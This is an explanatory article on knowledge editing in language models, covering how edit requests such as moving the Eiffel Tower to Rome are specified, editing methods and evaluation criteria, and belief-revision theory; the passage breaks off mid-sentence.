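# How the Target of a Knowledge Edit Is Specified in Language Models, and What the Specification Leaves Out

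## What an edit request is and how it differs from the fact

Knowledge editing, or model editing, means changing a trained language model's answers about one chosen fact while leaving its other answers as they were. A computer program cannot take a fact itself as input, so whoever wants the change must first write the fact down as data, such as a question with its new answer or a passage of text. This data is the edit request. Its form strongly affects how much of the fact the request contains and how much the method or the model has to supply.

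Much of the research uses counterfactual edits, which replace a true statement with a false one. For example, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, changed a small set of weights in the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. False statements make it easier to test whether an edit worked, because a model that answers "Rome" almost certainly got that answer from the edit.

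### How a model comes to answer "Paris"

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. After the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", as Meng and colleagues note, GPT reliably predicts "Seattle". The network first computes a score $z_v$ for each token $v$, its logit, and the softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

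$$p(v\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u}e^{z_u}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In a toy example with a three-token vocabulary and invented numbers, the logits after "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" are 6 for Paris, 3 for Rome and 2 for London. The probabilities are then 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the model outputs "Paris".

A model produces longer answers one token at a time. A textbook chapter from Stanford University gives the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Once the answer begins with "Charles", "Darwin" becomes the most probable next token. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

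The tower's location is stored somewhere in the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and not in a table of facts that the model looks up. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) points out that the same weights can support many other facts. This makes a small correction difficult, but models do need correcting. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3.5, which could not accurately describe the footballer Lionel Messi's latest achievements. Retraining the whole model to fix one such error would cost far too much. Plain fine-tuning on new text costs less, but it changes the weights without constraint, and the model can lose knowledge that it had. Researchers also edit facts to study how models store them: if changing particular weights changes a particular answer, that is evidence about how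 the model stores facts.

### The fact, the request, the method and the test

An editing method is a function that takes a model and an edit request and returns an edited model. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, write it in roughly this way:

$$f' = E(f, e)$$

where $f$ is the old model, $e$ the request, $E$ the method and $f'$ the result. Applying $E$ again and again, each time to the latest model and a new request, is sequential editing.

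This formula leaves out both the fact and the test. The fact is a state of the real world or an imagined one, such as the Eiffel Tower standing in Rome. The request is data that someone has written to represent that fact, such as the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with the target "Rome". The target is the output that the edited model should give. The test is a further set of prompts, usually different from the one in the request, that a researcher uses to judge $f'$. The same words can change roles between studies. In the rating guide of *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024), "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is the new fact, and raters mark a whole passage about the tower for its consistency with that fact. In another study, such a passage could be the request.

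The same fact can be expressed as many different edit requests. Wang and colleagues observe that a triple, a fact written as subject, relation and object, can correspond to many pairs of prompt and answer because the same question can be worded in many ways. The table shows the Eiffel Tower edit in the forms researchers use.

| Form of the request | The Eiffel Tower edit in that form |
|---|---|
| Prompt and target | "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" → "Rome" |
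| Triple | (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome), replacing (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris) |
| Paraphrase set | "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" → "Rome"; "The city with the Eiffel Tower in it is" → "Rome" |
| List of consequences | "In which country is the Eiffel Tower?" → "Italy"; "To see the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to" → "Rome" |
| Passage | "Visitors to Rome can climb the Eiffel Tower, which has stood in the Italian capital since 1889 …" |
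| Set of documents | A description, several paragraphs long, of a world with the tower in Rome, and many guidebook pages, news items and letters that agree with it |
| Prompts to leave alone, added to any of the above | "Where is the Louvre?" → the same answer as before |

One request also allows many edited models. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, treat the request as a target string that describes the fact, and conclude that a perfect fit to that string guarantees only the string. Any question outside the request has probability zero in the data that the method fits, so the fit places no condition on the model's answer to it. Two edited models may both satisfy the request by completing the original prompt with "Rome", while one puts the tower in Italy and the other leaves it in France. Which model results depends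 on what Ye and colleagues call inductive bias, meaning properties that the model had before the edit and choices built into the method, such as which layer it may alter.

Even at the one prompt it contains, an edit request doesn't specify the probabilities of the other answers. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) point out that softmax allows two ways to make a target more probable: raising its own logit or lowering the others. In the toy example, raising Rome's logit from 3 to 6.7 gives Rome a probability of about two thirds. So does leaving Rome at 3 and lowering Paris from 6 to 1. But London ends up below 1 per cent after the first edit and close to 25 per cent after the second. A request that contains only "Rome" doesn't specify which of these edits to make.

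### Families of editing method

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the request, using gradient descent to lower $-\log p(y\mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the target. Researchers long treated it as a disruptive baseline, but Jeong and colleagues and others have shown that its results depend heavily on which loss is used and which weights are trained. Synthetic document finetuning is the same kind of training, with many generated documents as the request.

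A learned editor, or hypernetwork, is a second neural network that turns an edit request into a change to the model's weights. Developers first train it on many sample edits. The usual examples are KE and MEND, which transforms the gradient that fine-tuning would have used. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that MEND took about half a second to make ten edits to GPT-J, after more than seven hours of training the editor.

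Locate-then-edit methods identify weights that matter when the model processes the subject's name, then directly compute a change to those weights. ROME, the method behind the Eiffel Tower example, writes one fact into one layer. MEMIT spreads thousands of facts over several layers, and AlphaEdit is a later refinement.

A last family of methods leaves the original weights unchanged and places the fact in the prompt or in an external memory. In-context editing, as *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, adds retrieved demonstrations to the prompt of a frozen model. SERAC, presented by Mitchell, Lin and colleagues in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), stores the requests in a cache. A small classifier estimates whether an incoming question falls under one of them, and if so, a separate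 model answers in place of the original. In this family, the "edited model" is the original model plus the prompt or components added to it. Ren and colleagues compared a simple retrieval baseline with methods that rewrite weights, and the baseline did better in every condition they tested.

### Scope and the four criteria

SERAC's classifier has to identify which questions an edit should affect. The scope of an edit, the standard term from the same paper, is the set of prompts whose correct answers the edit should change. Prompts in the set are in scope, and all others are out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues use the request "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". Its scope includes rewordings of the question, "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?", and the true-or-false statement that Theresa May is the UK PM. They call an in-scope prompt hard if the answer takes some reasoning, and an out-of-scope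 prompt hard if it closely resembles an in-scope one. For the Eiffel Tower edit, "In which country is the Eiffel Tower?" is a hard in-scope prompt and "Where is the Louvre?" is a hard out-of-scope one. A question about the boiling point of water is an easy out-of-scope prompt.

Yao and colleagues put the requirement into a formula. With $(x_e, y_e)$ for the prompt and target of the request, $I$ for the in-scope prompts and $O$ for the out-of-scope ones, a successful edit satisfies

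$$f'(x)=y_e\ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } I,\qquad f'(x)=f(x)\ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } O$$

This is narrower than Mitchell's definition. The first condition assigns the same answer, $y_e$, to every in-scope prompt, which works for rewordings but fails for the question about the country, where the right answer is "Italy" rather than "Rome". Wang and colleagues also define scope narrowly, as the inputs that ask about the same subject and relation as the edit. Success "in scope" may therefore refer to quite different sets of prompts in different papers.

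Controlling an edit's scope is a separate engineering problem. *ALOE* (2026) distinguishes the write problem, how to encode the new fact, from the address problem, where in the model's internal states the update should act. An edit to someone's birthplace should change the model's answer to every rewording of the birthplace question, but not its answers about the person's employer. The model has only memorised one prompt if the address is too narrow, and it gives the new answer to unrelated questions if the address is too broad.

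Researchers usually judge the result by four criteria. Three of them share one formula and differ only in the prompts. For a set $S$ of test prompts with their wanted answers, let

$$A(S)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\;\mathbb{1}\Big\{\arg\max_{y'} f'(y'\mid x)=y\Big\}$$

The term $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 when it does not, so $A(S)$ is simply the share of prompts in $S$ for which the edited model's most probable answer is the wanted one. In Yao and colleagues' definitions:

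$$\text{Reliability}=A(\{(x_e,y_e)\}),\qquad \text{Generalisation}=A(N(x_e,y_e)),\qquad \text{Portability}=A(P(x_e,y_e))$$

Reliability is accuracy on the request itself. Generalisation is accuracy on $N$, the equivalent prompts, which in practice are mostly rewordings. Portability is accuracy on $P$, a set of questions that require the model to use the new fact. These questions name the subject by an alias, reverse the relation, or need one further step of reasoning. As an example of the last kind, if an edit changes where the engineer Watts Humphrey studied from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the model should place his student years in Ann Arbor rather than Dublin.

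The fourth criterion, locality, compares the edited model with the old one:

$$\text{Locality}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim O(x_e,y_e)}\;\mathbb{1}\{f'(x)=f(x)\}$$

No correct answer appears in it. If the old model put the Louvre in Lyon, an edit with perfect locality keeps it there.

The scores can come apart sharply. Jeong and colleagues applied the same 3,000 requests from CounterFact, a collection of counterfactual edits, to the model Llama3-8B-Instruct with several methods. An earlier fine-tuning method, LocFT-BF, reached 99.77 per cent reliability and 1.87 per cent locality. KLOD, their own, reached 99.70 and 44.75. Judged by the requests alone, the two are practically the same edit. (Both reliability figures come from a test that feeds the model the correct preceding tokens of the answer, which can flatter it.)

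Portability was the last of these measures to be introduced, and many papers still omit it; *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes reliability, generalisation and locality as the traditional three. Yao and colleagues introduced portability because reworded questions were too easy a test. After edits with ROME, GPT-J answered 94.9 per cent of reworded questions correctly, but only 50.9 per cent of those that needed one further step. However, when Ye and colleagues applied several classic editing methods to recent models and asked complex questions in an ordinary chat, a high proportion of the answers used the edited fact. The usual portability test requires the model to answer immediately after the prompt, so it cannot first work through how the new fact combines with others.

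Papers use these terms less consistently than the formulas suggest. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), "locality" means that an edit changes few parameters, and "specificity" means that it leaves other facts unchanged. The 2026 work on in-context editing counts logically dependent questions under "generality", though Yao and colleagues would have put them under portability. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) combines reliability and generalisation into "edit success" and adds a fluency criterion, because some edited models repeat themselves or produce the target whenever the subject comes up.

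Reliability depends only on the request, but the other three criteria also depend on the sets $N$, $P$ and $O$, which somebody has to choose. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous, and they address this by training SERAC on examples already sorted into in-scope and out-of-scope, some automatically and some by hand. A reader commenting on Thibodeau's *But is it really in Rome?* (2022), a critique of the Eiffel Tower edit, suggested that even with ideal editing powers, "the task of editing a model's understanding is underspecified".

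## Deciding what else should change

Even if an editing method changed every answer its user wanted changed and no others, the user would still have to say which answers those are. Some are easy to identify. If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, it would be in Italy, and tourists would fly to Rome to see it. Many other answers depend on how the tower got there. Someone might have moved it after it had stood in Paris for more than a century, or Gustave Eiffel's company might have built it in Rome to begin with. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is true in both cases, so it doesn't specify whether the tower was ever in Paris.

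### Moved to Rome, or built there?

The table lists five questions whose right answers depend on whether engineers moved the tower to Rome in 2020 or it was built there in 1889. Each number is an invented credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1 that the answer is "yes". The last column is for someone who knows only that the tower is in Rome and gives the move a credence of 0.7 and the Roman construction 0.3. Each number in that column is 0.7 times the row's first credence plus 0.3 times its second.

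| Question | Moved in 2020 | Built there in 1889 | Knowing only "it is in Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the tower stand in Paris in 1950? | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Has a crew ever taken the tower apart? | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Do most Romans over 60 remember the city without it? | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Did Roman officials approve the building work in the 1880s? | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Did Rome host the World's Fair of 1889? | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

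The real tower was built for a World's Fair in Paris. If Eiffel's company had built it in Rome, the fair would probably have been there too, but Paris might have held one without a tower. So even "built in Rome in 1889" leaves the last question partly open. A researcher who puts any of these questions in a test with one right answer is assuming a version of events that the edit request doesn't specify.

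The split of 0.7 to 0.3 comes from what the person believed earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the standard steps for updating credences on evidence. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.9990 that the tower has never left Paris, 0.0007 that it has moved to Rome and 0.0003 that it has always been in Rome. On learning that it is in Rome, this person drops the first credence to zero and multiplies the other two by the same factor so that they add up to 1, which gives 0.7 and 0.3. The ratio between them stays the same because the evidence fits both possibilities equally well. Someone who started with 0.0002 and 0.0008 would reason just as correctly from the same sentence to 0.2 and 0.8, and should then think it unlikely that the tower stood in Paris in 1950.

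Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) call this the problem of background beliefs, one of the open problems they list in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. Their example is an old puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green apple, which is neither black nor a raven, is evidence that all ravens are black, absurd as that seems. How much a person should learn from the apple depends on their prior belief about how many objects are still unseen. If every raven so far was black and only one object in the world remains, finding out that it is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. If billions remain, the apple is almost no evidence.

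A strange answer after a model edit may be a fault of the editing method or a reasonable conclusion from something the model already believed. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had checked a model's background beliefs before judging its answers. They suggest doing so by questioning the model or by reading its internal states. But even with a complete list of those beliefs, researchers might not agree on the correct answers, because Bayesians disagree about which starting credences are acceptable. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent credences, while objective Bayesians also require them to be free from bias.

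Human judges can't easily supply the numbers either. Hase and colleagues imagine telling a model that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, and ask how probable it should then be that the species is venomous. Most people don't know, and experts may reasonably disagree. If, for example, half the judges answered 0.1 and half answered 0.6, the average would be 0.35, which no judge chose.

### Choosing among possible worlds

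Some edits are consistent with several possible worlds and give little reason to prefer any of them. Hase and colleagues use the statement that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country, so it is not obvious what probability the edited model should give to "American" as Obama's nationality. The same problem arises with many requests that only deny something. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new address could be almost anywhere.

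Philosophers have a well-known proposal for picking a world. According to Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when some world with both A and C is more similar to the actual world than any world with A but without C. Everything then depends on what counts as similar. For ordinary suppositions about a particular time, Lewis ranks four considerations:

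1. Avoid large and widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches the actual world perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters people care about.

On this ranking, the tower was built in Paris and later moved to Rome. A world where officials in Paris sold the tower in the 2010s matches real history perfectly until shortly before the sale, while a world where it was built in Rome departs from real history in the 1880s. A world where the tower jumps to Rome overnight would match for even longer, but it would break the laws of nature on a huge scale, so the first consideration rules it out.

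That would settle the matter if the request were a supposition about a particular time, but the triple (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome) has no date, and Lewis admits that suppositions such as "If kangaroos had no tails" aren't about particular times. Lewis also thinks that context can change which similarities matter. Depending on the conversation, it can be right to say that Julius Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had commanded in the Korean War, or that he would have used catapults. The theory is also about supposing something false, whereas a person who corrects an out-of-date model wants it to learn something true. Hase and colleagues accept that Lewis's approach gives sensible results in some cases, but in others nobody can tell which world is closer.

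The choice between moving and building also corresponds to a distinction from database theory, which Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon draw in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). An update brings a knowledge base into line with a world that has changed. A revision adds new information about a world that has stayed the same. If the tower moved, the model needs an update, and its knowledge of Paris in 1950 was right and should stay. If the tower was always in Rome, the model needs a revision, because that knowledge was wrong. Katsuno and Mendelzon argue that the standard rules for revision need drastic changes before they can describe updates, so the rules for a good edit depend on whether the world changed, which the usual request leaves out.

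Other edits would change so much that nobody can list the possible worlds to choose from. Hase and colleagues ask whether, if the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo missions would have brought back cheese and told the public it was moon rock. The history of the solar system would also have to change, in ways that are hard even to begin to describe. Hase and colleagues still want a method to be able to make such edits, with an exception for something like 2 + 2 = 5, because an edit to a core belief is the hardest test of whether people can correct a model at all. Nobody can therefore write an answer key for the most demanding tests.

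### What to give up, and whom to believe

The standard rules for revision that Katsuno and Mendelzon had in mind are those of the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It treats beliefs as all-or-nothing and has no credences. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes, an agent's beliefs form a set $K$ of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. To revise $K$ by a new sentence $p$, the agent first removes enough for $K$ to stop implying "not $p$", and then adds $p$ along with its consequences:

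$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

Here $\div$ stands for removal and $+$ for addition. The addition is mechanical, but the removal involves a choice. Someone who believes that the tower is in Paris and that nothing stands in two cities at once could accept that the tower is in Rome by giving up either belief. AGM's rules require the result to contain $p$, to be consistent if $p$ is, and to lose no more than necessary. They don't determine which belief to give up, so the theory needs something more, such as a ranking of beliefs by how much they explain. General laws rank above single facts, so this person would keep the rule about two cities and give up the belief that the tower is in Paris. But the ranking is less helpful in choosing between "the tower stood in Paris in 1950" and "nobody has ever moved the tower", because neither is a law.

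An agent's present beliefs also don't always determine the right revision. In an example from the Encyclopedia, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and, independently, that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it, and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. The two sets of beliefs have the same consequences, so Abe and Bob would answer every question alike. Then both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy. Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, but Bob no longer does. Two language models could likewise give the same answer to every question before an edit and still need to give different answers after it.

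A person who hears surprising news can usually ask where it came from. An editing method typically receives only a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" and the target "London", which Hase and colleagues call the problem of missing context. If an edit placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome came with last week's newspaper report of cranes at work there, the reader would know that the tower had moved. A correction to a history of the 1880s would suggest instead that the tower had been built in Rome. Context also helps with vague statements. Whether half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck depends on what the speaker counts as an expense, and two people in conversation may already have agreed on that.

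The source also matters for deciding whether to accept the edit at all. AGM requires the new sentence to end up among the beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the most controversial of AGM's basic rules for revision, and other theories drop it. In Makinson's screened revision, the agent has a protected core of beliefs and rejects any input that conflicts with them. Developers might want something similar in a chatbot that strangers will try to mislead, or in a model that attackers may retrain to remove its safeguards. But a developer fixing an error wants the model to accept the edit. Hase and colleagues point out that these aims lead to opposite standards of success, and that tests of editing don't distinguish them.

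All these theories are about agents with beliefs, and Hase and colleagues doubt that language models fully qualify. A model trained on text by millions of people may imitate many authors rather than hold one view, so it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. It may also be more like a database, in which case people, rather than the model, are responsible for keeping the entries consistent. Training to predict the next token on a fixed collection of text puts little pressure on a model to learn how to revise beliefs, so a few more steps of the same training may not cause anything like revision. But they also cite evidence that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative, and they think training for truthfulness may give a model some beliefs of its own.

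Even the credences in the table could mean two things in a model. The model might give the word "yes" a probability of 0.70, or it might be certain to output "Yes, I am 70 per cent sure". Editing one doesn't necessarily change the other, and Hase and colleagues think nobody knows which of the two reflects what a trained chatbot believes.

### Deduction anchors

*EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes what an edit request leaves out. It calls the missing part the deduction anchor, meaning the existing knowledge held fixed while working out the edit's consequences.

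The account treats knowledge as a set $K$ of propositions, which are statements that are either true or false. To decide whether a language model $\Theta$ knows a proposition $k$, Liu and colleagues choose a test prompt $x_k$ with an answer $y_k$, such as "Messi was born in" and "Argentina", and set a threshold:

$$K_{\Theta}=\{\,k : P(y_k\mid x_k,\Theta)\ge 1-\varepsilon\,\},\qquad 0\le\varepsilon<0.5$$

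In the toy example with three tokens, "Paris" had a probability of 0.936. The tower's location therefore counts as known if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, but not if it is 0.05. Since $\varepsilon$ is below one half, two different answers to the same prompt cannot both count as known.

The deductive closure of a set of statements $K$, written $B(K)$, contains everything that follows logically from $K$. For example, if $K$ contains "Tom was born in New York City" and "New York City is in the United States", then $B(K)$ also contains "Tom was born in the United States". A set is deductively closed if it contains all its consequences. Rules of deduction for everyday statements are hard to write down, so Liu and colleagues use a language model to decide what follows. They put the known statements in its prompt and count a new statement as following from them if the model gives the matching answer with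 a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. This model can be stronger than the one being edited.

Now let $E$ be the edit and $A$ the anchor, a part of $K$. The editing boundary is $B(A\cup E)$, everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together. The edited knowledge $K'$ comes from two steps:

$$D=\{\,p\in K : \neg p\in B(A\cup E)\,\},\qquad K'=B\big((K\setminus D)\cup E\big)$$

The set $D$ is the old knowledge that contradicts the boundary. One deletes $D$, then adds the edit and everything that follows from it. The remaining knowledge, $K\setminus D$, must also have no consequence that contradicts the boundary. Unlike the formula by Yao and colleagues, the boundary can include "the tower is in Italy".

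Suppose a small $K$ contains four statements: the tower is in Paris, Paris is in France, the tower is in France, and Rome is in Italy. The edit is "the tower is in Rome". The logic includes the rules that a thing is in only one city, that a city is in only one country, and that whatever is in a city is in that city's country. Each of four choices of anchor gives a different result.

| Anchor | What follows from the anchor and the edit | Result |
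|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The tower is not in Paris | "The tower is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" both stay, and with the edit they contradict each other |
| Everything the edit doesn't contradict by itself | The tower is in Italy, and also in France | The boundary already contradicts itself |
| Paris is in France; Rome is in Italy | The tower is in Italy, not France | Consistent |
| Paris is in France; the tower is in France | Rome is in France | Consistent |

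The failures of the empty anchor and the maximal anchor are examples of two theorems by Liu and colleagues. Both theorems apply to edits that contradict something in $K$ and are "non-local", meaning that $K$ contains two statements that are each compatible with the edit but not both at once. Here, those statements are "the tower is in France" and "Rome is in Italy". For every such edit, the empty anchor and the maximal anchor both violate the consistency condition, although some other anchor satisfies it.

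They criticize most earlier work for assuming an empty anchor, so that only rewordings of the edit change. They criticize Cohen and colleagues' 2023 study of ripple effects for assuming a maximal one. The first criticism is a little unfair to Mitchell and colleagues, whom they cite for it, because the scope of the Boris Johnson edit also included the question of which country he led.

In a further theorem, Liu and colleagues claim that when the condition fails, $K'$ includes every proposition, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. They call this knowledge explosion. It does occur with the empty anchor, but with the maximal anchor their own formula gives nearly the opposite result. A self-contradictory boundary contradicts every old statement, so $D$ is the whole of $K$, and only the edit and its consequences survive. For example, the model would lose the fact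 that Paris is in France. The edit is useless in both cases, but the theorem's proof doesn't apply to the second, because it assumes that the anchor survives the deletion.

The last two rows of the table matter more in practice. Both are consistent, so consistency gives no reason to prefer a Rome in Italy over a Rome in France. To show that a good anchor exists, Liu and colleagues go through $K$ in some order and keep each statement that is compatible with the edit and the statements already kept. A different order can produce a different anchor. Whether the tower was moved to Rome or built there also depends on which statements the anchor contains. With "the tower stood in Paris in 1950", the edited model is in the world where the tower moved, and with "nobody has ever moved the tower", it is in the world where the tower was always in Rome.

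### Is a model's knowledge closed?

The theory assumes that the model's knowledge is deductively closed before the edit. Liu and colleagues concede that this may be only approximately true of current models, and the small model that Hase and colleagues trained for their experiment gave incoherent probabilities to logically related sentences even before they edited it. But the assumption has problems that a better model wouldn't remove.

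One gap comes from the threshold, and even a perfectly coherent reasoner would have it. If $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a model believes two unrelated statements with a probability of 0.93 each, both count as known. The probability that both are true is $0.93\times0.93\approx0.865$, so their conjunction doesn't count as known, although it follows from them.

Closure also adds many trivial consequences. If $K$ contains "the tower is in Paris", a closed $K$ also contains "the tower is in Paris or it has an even number of rivets" and "the tower is in Paris or it has an odd number of rivets". If the boundary implies nothing about rivets, it contradicts neither sentence, so both survive the deletion. Together they imply that the tower is in Paris, since the number can't be both even and odd, and this restores the contradiction. The sensible anchor in the third row of the table therefore works for a list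 of four statements but fails for the closure of that list. For a closed $K$, the condition holds only if the boundary determines whether each sentence in the language is true or false, and no one could write a request that complete.

Belief-revision theory has a remedy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls belief bases. The agent has a list of basic beliefs and gives up a merely derived belief when it loses its support. If the agent gives up "the tower is in Paris", it also gives up both sentences about rivets. To apply this to a language model, someone would have to specify which of its beliefs are basic, and the example of Abe and Bob shows that the model's answers may not reveal this.

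Real models don't start asserting every proposition when they meet a contradiction, so Liu and colleagues expect them only to become unsure. Two conflicting answers to one prompt can't both have a probability above the threshold, and they suppose that both will fall below it. To test this, they asked models which country a city A is in, first with the question alone and then with a false statement in front of it. The statement had the form "A is located near to B", where B was one of various cities in other countries. They measured certainty as the probability of the model's most likely answer. Certainty fell when the statement was added, and it seemed to fall further in models that reason better.

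This supports the prediction, but the statement was only added to the prompt, and the weights stayed the same. The comparison prompt also had no added sentence, so some of the fall could come from mentioning another place. A true sentence about a nearby city could have served as a control. "Near" isn't a strict contradiction either, since cities on opposite sides of a border can be close together. The conflict arises only if the model also keeps the distance between the two countries fixed.

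Liu and colleagues interpret the lower certainty as a loss of knowledge, which it is for someone who wanted to change only one fact. But a careful reader who had to accept that Paris is near Tokyo would also become less sure which country Paris is in, because either city might be the one that is out of place. Similarly, "the tower is in Rome" doesn't specify where the tower stood in 1950. A user could remove the doubt by listing the facts to hold fixed. Liu and colleagues mention this option but didn't try it; they added a description of an event to the request instead.

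## Writing the edit as a prompt and an answer

The smallest edit request is a single prompt $x$ with a single target $y$, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome". An editing method converts the pair into a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

$$L(x,y)=-\log p(y\mid x)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the target. The loss is zero when the model gives the whole target a probability of 1. In the toy example where Paris had a probability of 0.936, Rome 0.047 and London 0.017, the loss for "Rome" is about 3.1.

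The slope of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the target. A small training step therefore pushes Rome's logit up with a strength of 0.953, Paris's down with 0.936 and London's down with 0.017. But training can only change these logits by changing the model's weights, which also produce the logits for every other prompt.

In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) introduced the task of changing chosen facts in a model while keeping the rest. They worked with models such as BERT, which fill in a blank instead of continuing a text. To change the model's answer about where the Della Pia Glacier is, which was originally Antarctica, they trained it on the question "What is the continent that Della Pia Glacier is located?", followed by a blank and a new answer such as "Asia". They then tested it with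 a different wording. Plain training on such examples gave high accuracy on the changed facts and almost zero on the others.

Ideally, Zhu and colleagues would have limited how much the loss could rise on all the other facts, but checking this during training was too expensive. They limited how far the weights could move instead:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L(x_i,y_i;\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert\le\delta$$

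The original weights are $\theta_0$, the new ones $\theta$, and $m$ is the number of training examples. If $\delta$ is too small, the model hardly learns the new facts, and if it is too large, the limit has no effect. The edit request doesn't specify $\delta$. Zhu and colleagues picked the value that gave the highest average of the accuracies on changed and unchanged facts.

Later methods kept the same loss. According to *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), all the editing methods then in use relied mainly on making the target probable given the prompt, and differed mostly in how they changed the weights. Some methods also add to the request. MEMIT, for example, averages the loss over several copies of the prompt, each with random text in front.

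### Wording the pair

The same fact can go into the pair as a statement to complete or as a question to answer, and this choice can determine which later prompts the model answers correctly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained Pythia-410M, a small model, on the capitals of invented countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". The trained model completed that statement correctly for 99.5 per cent of the countries they tested. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", as in a list, it got none right, and four times as much training didn't help.

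The model had still learned the capitals. When Jang and colleagues copied its internal state from just before the answer in the statement to the same point in the list prompt, accuracy rose from zero to 96.3 per cent. The last few words of the prompt mattered most. In a related run with five kinds of fact, ending the list prompt with "is" instead of a colon raised accuracy on capitals from 0.2 to 81.4 per cent.

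Phrasing the prompt as a question may be safer. *From Style to Facts* (2025) reports that question-answer pairs were generally the most effective format for fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 models. Training on these pairs also improved the models' ability to fill in blanks in Wikipedia text, whereas training on Wikipedia-style articles didn't improve their answers to questions. But the best format also depended on the test, since models did better when the training and test formats matched.

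The target can be one word or many sentences. If it is only "Rome", the request doesn't specify what comes next. When Ye and colleagues tested one edited model, its output stated the new fact and then retracted it. A longer target prevents this by including the continuation, but most of its tokens may have little to do with the fact. *DynEdit* (2026), a method for long targets, therefore gives more weight to the informative parts. It reports its largest gains on material such as mathematics, code and poetry, where a correct edit depends on a few critical tokens and on the coherence of the whole.

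The success of an edit also depends on which tokens the loss covers. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, fine-tuned one layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct on long answers and scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the target text from 0 to 100. The score on the edited question was 12.19 when the loss covered only the final prediction token and 99.99 when it covered every token of the target.

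Longer targets make it easier to overestimate an edit's success. Suppose the target is "Rome, Italy" and the edited model still prefers "Paris" as the first word but, given "Rome", correctly continues with a comma and "Italy". A test that uses teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens, counts two of the three tokens as right, even though a user would see "Paris, France". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares this kind of test with one in which the model continues from its own words, and finds that every method scored lower on the second, with the largest drops among the weaker methods.

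The last choice is between plain text and chat format. A chat model receives each message inside a template, which may include an instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant" and markers that open the user's and the assistant's turns. The template is part of $x$, so "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" as plain text and as a chat message are different prompts. Xiong and colleagues found that using the template during editing considerably improved the results in every setting they compared. The format also matters in testing. Ye and colleagues' edits looked much better in chat than in the usual plain-text tests.

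### Why a perfect fit leaves other answers open

However someone words the pair, it contains very little text. Ye and colleagues' conclusion that a perfect fit guarantees only this text rests on a general result about language models. Multiplying a model's next-token probabilities along a whole text $s$ gives the probability of that text, $P(s)$. The standard measure of how well the model fits a data distribution $p$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

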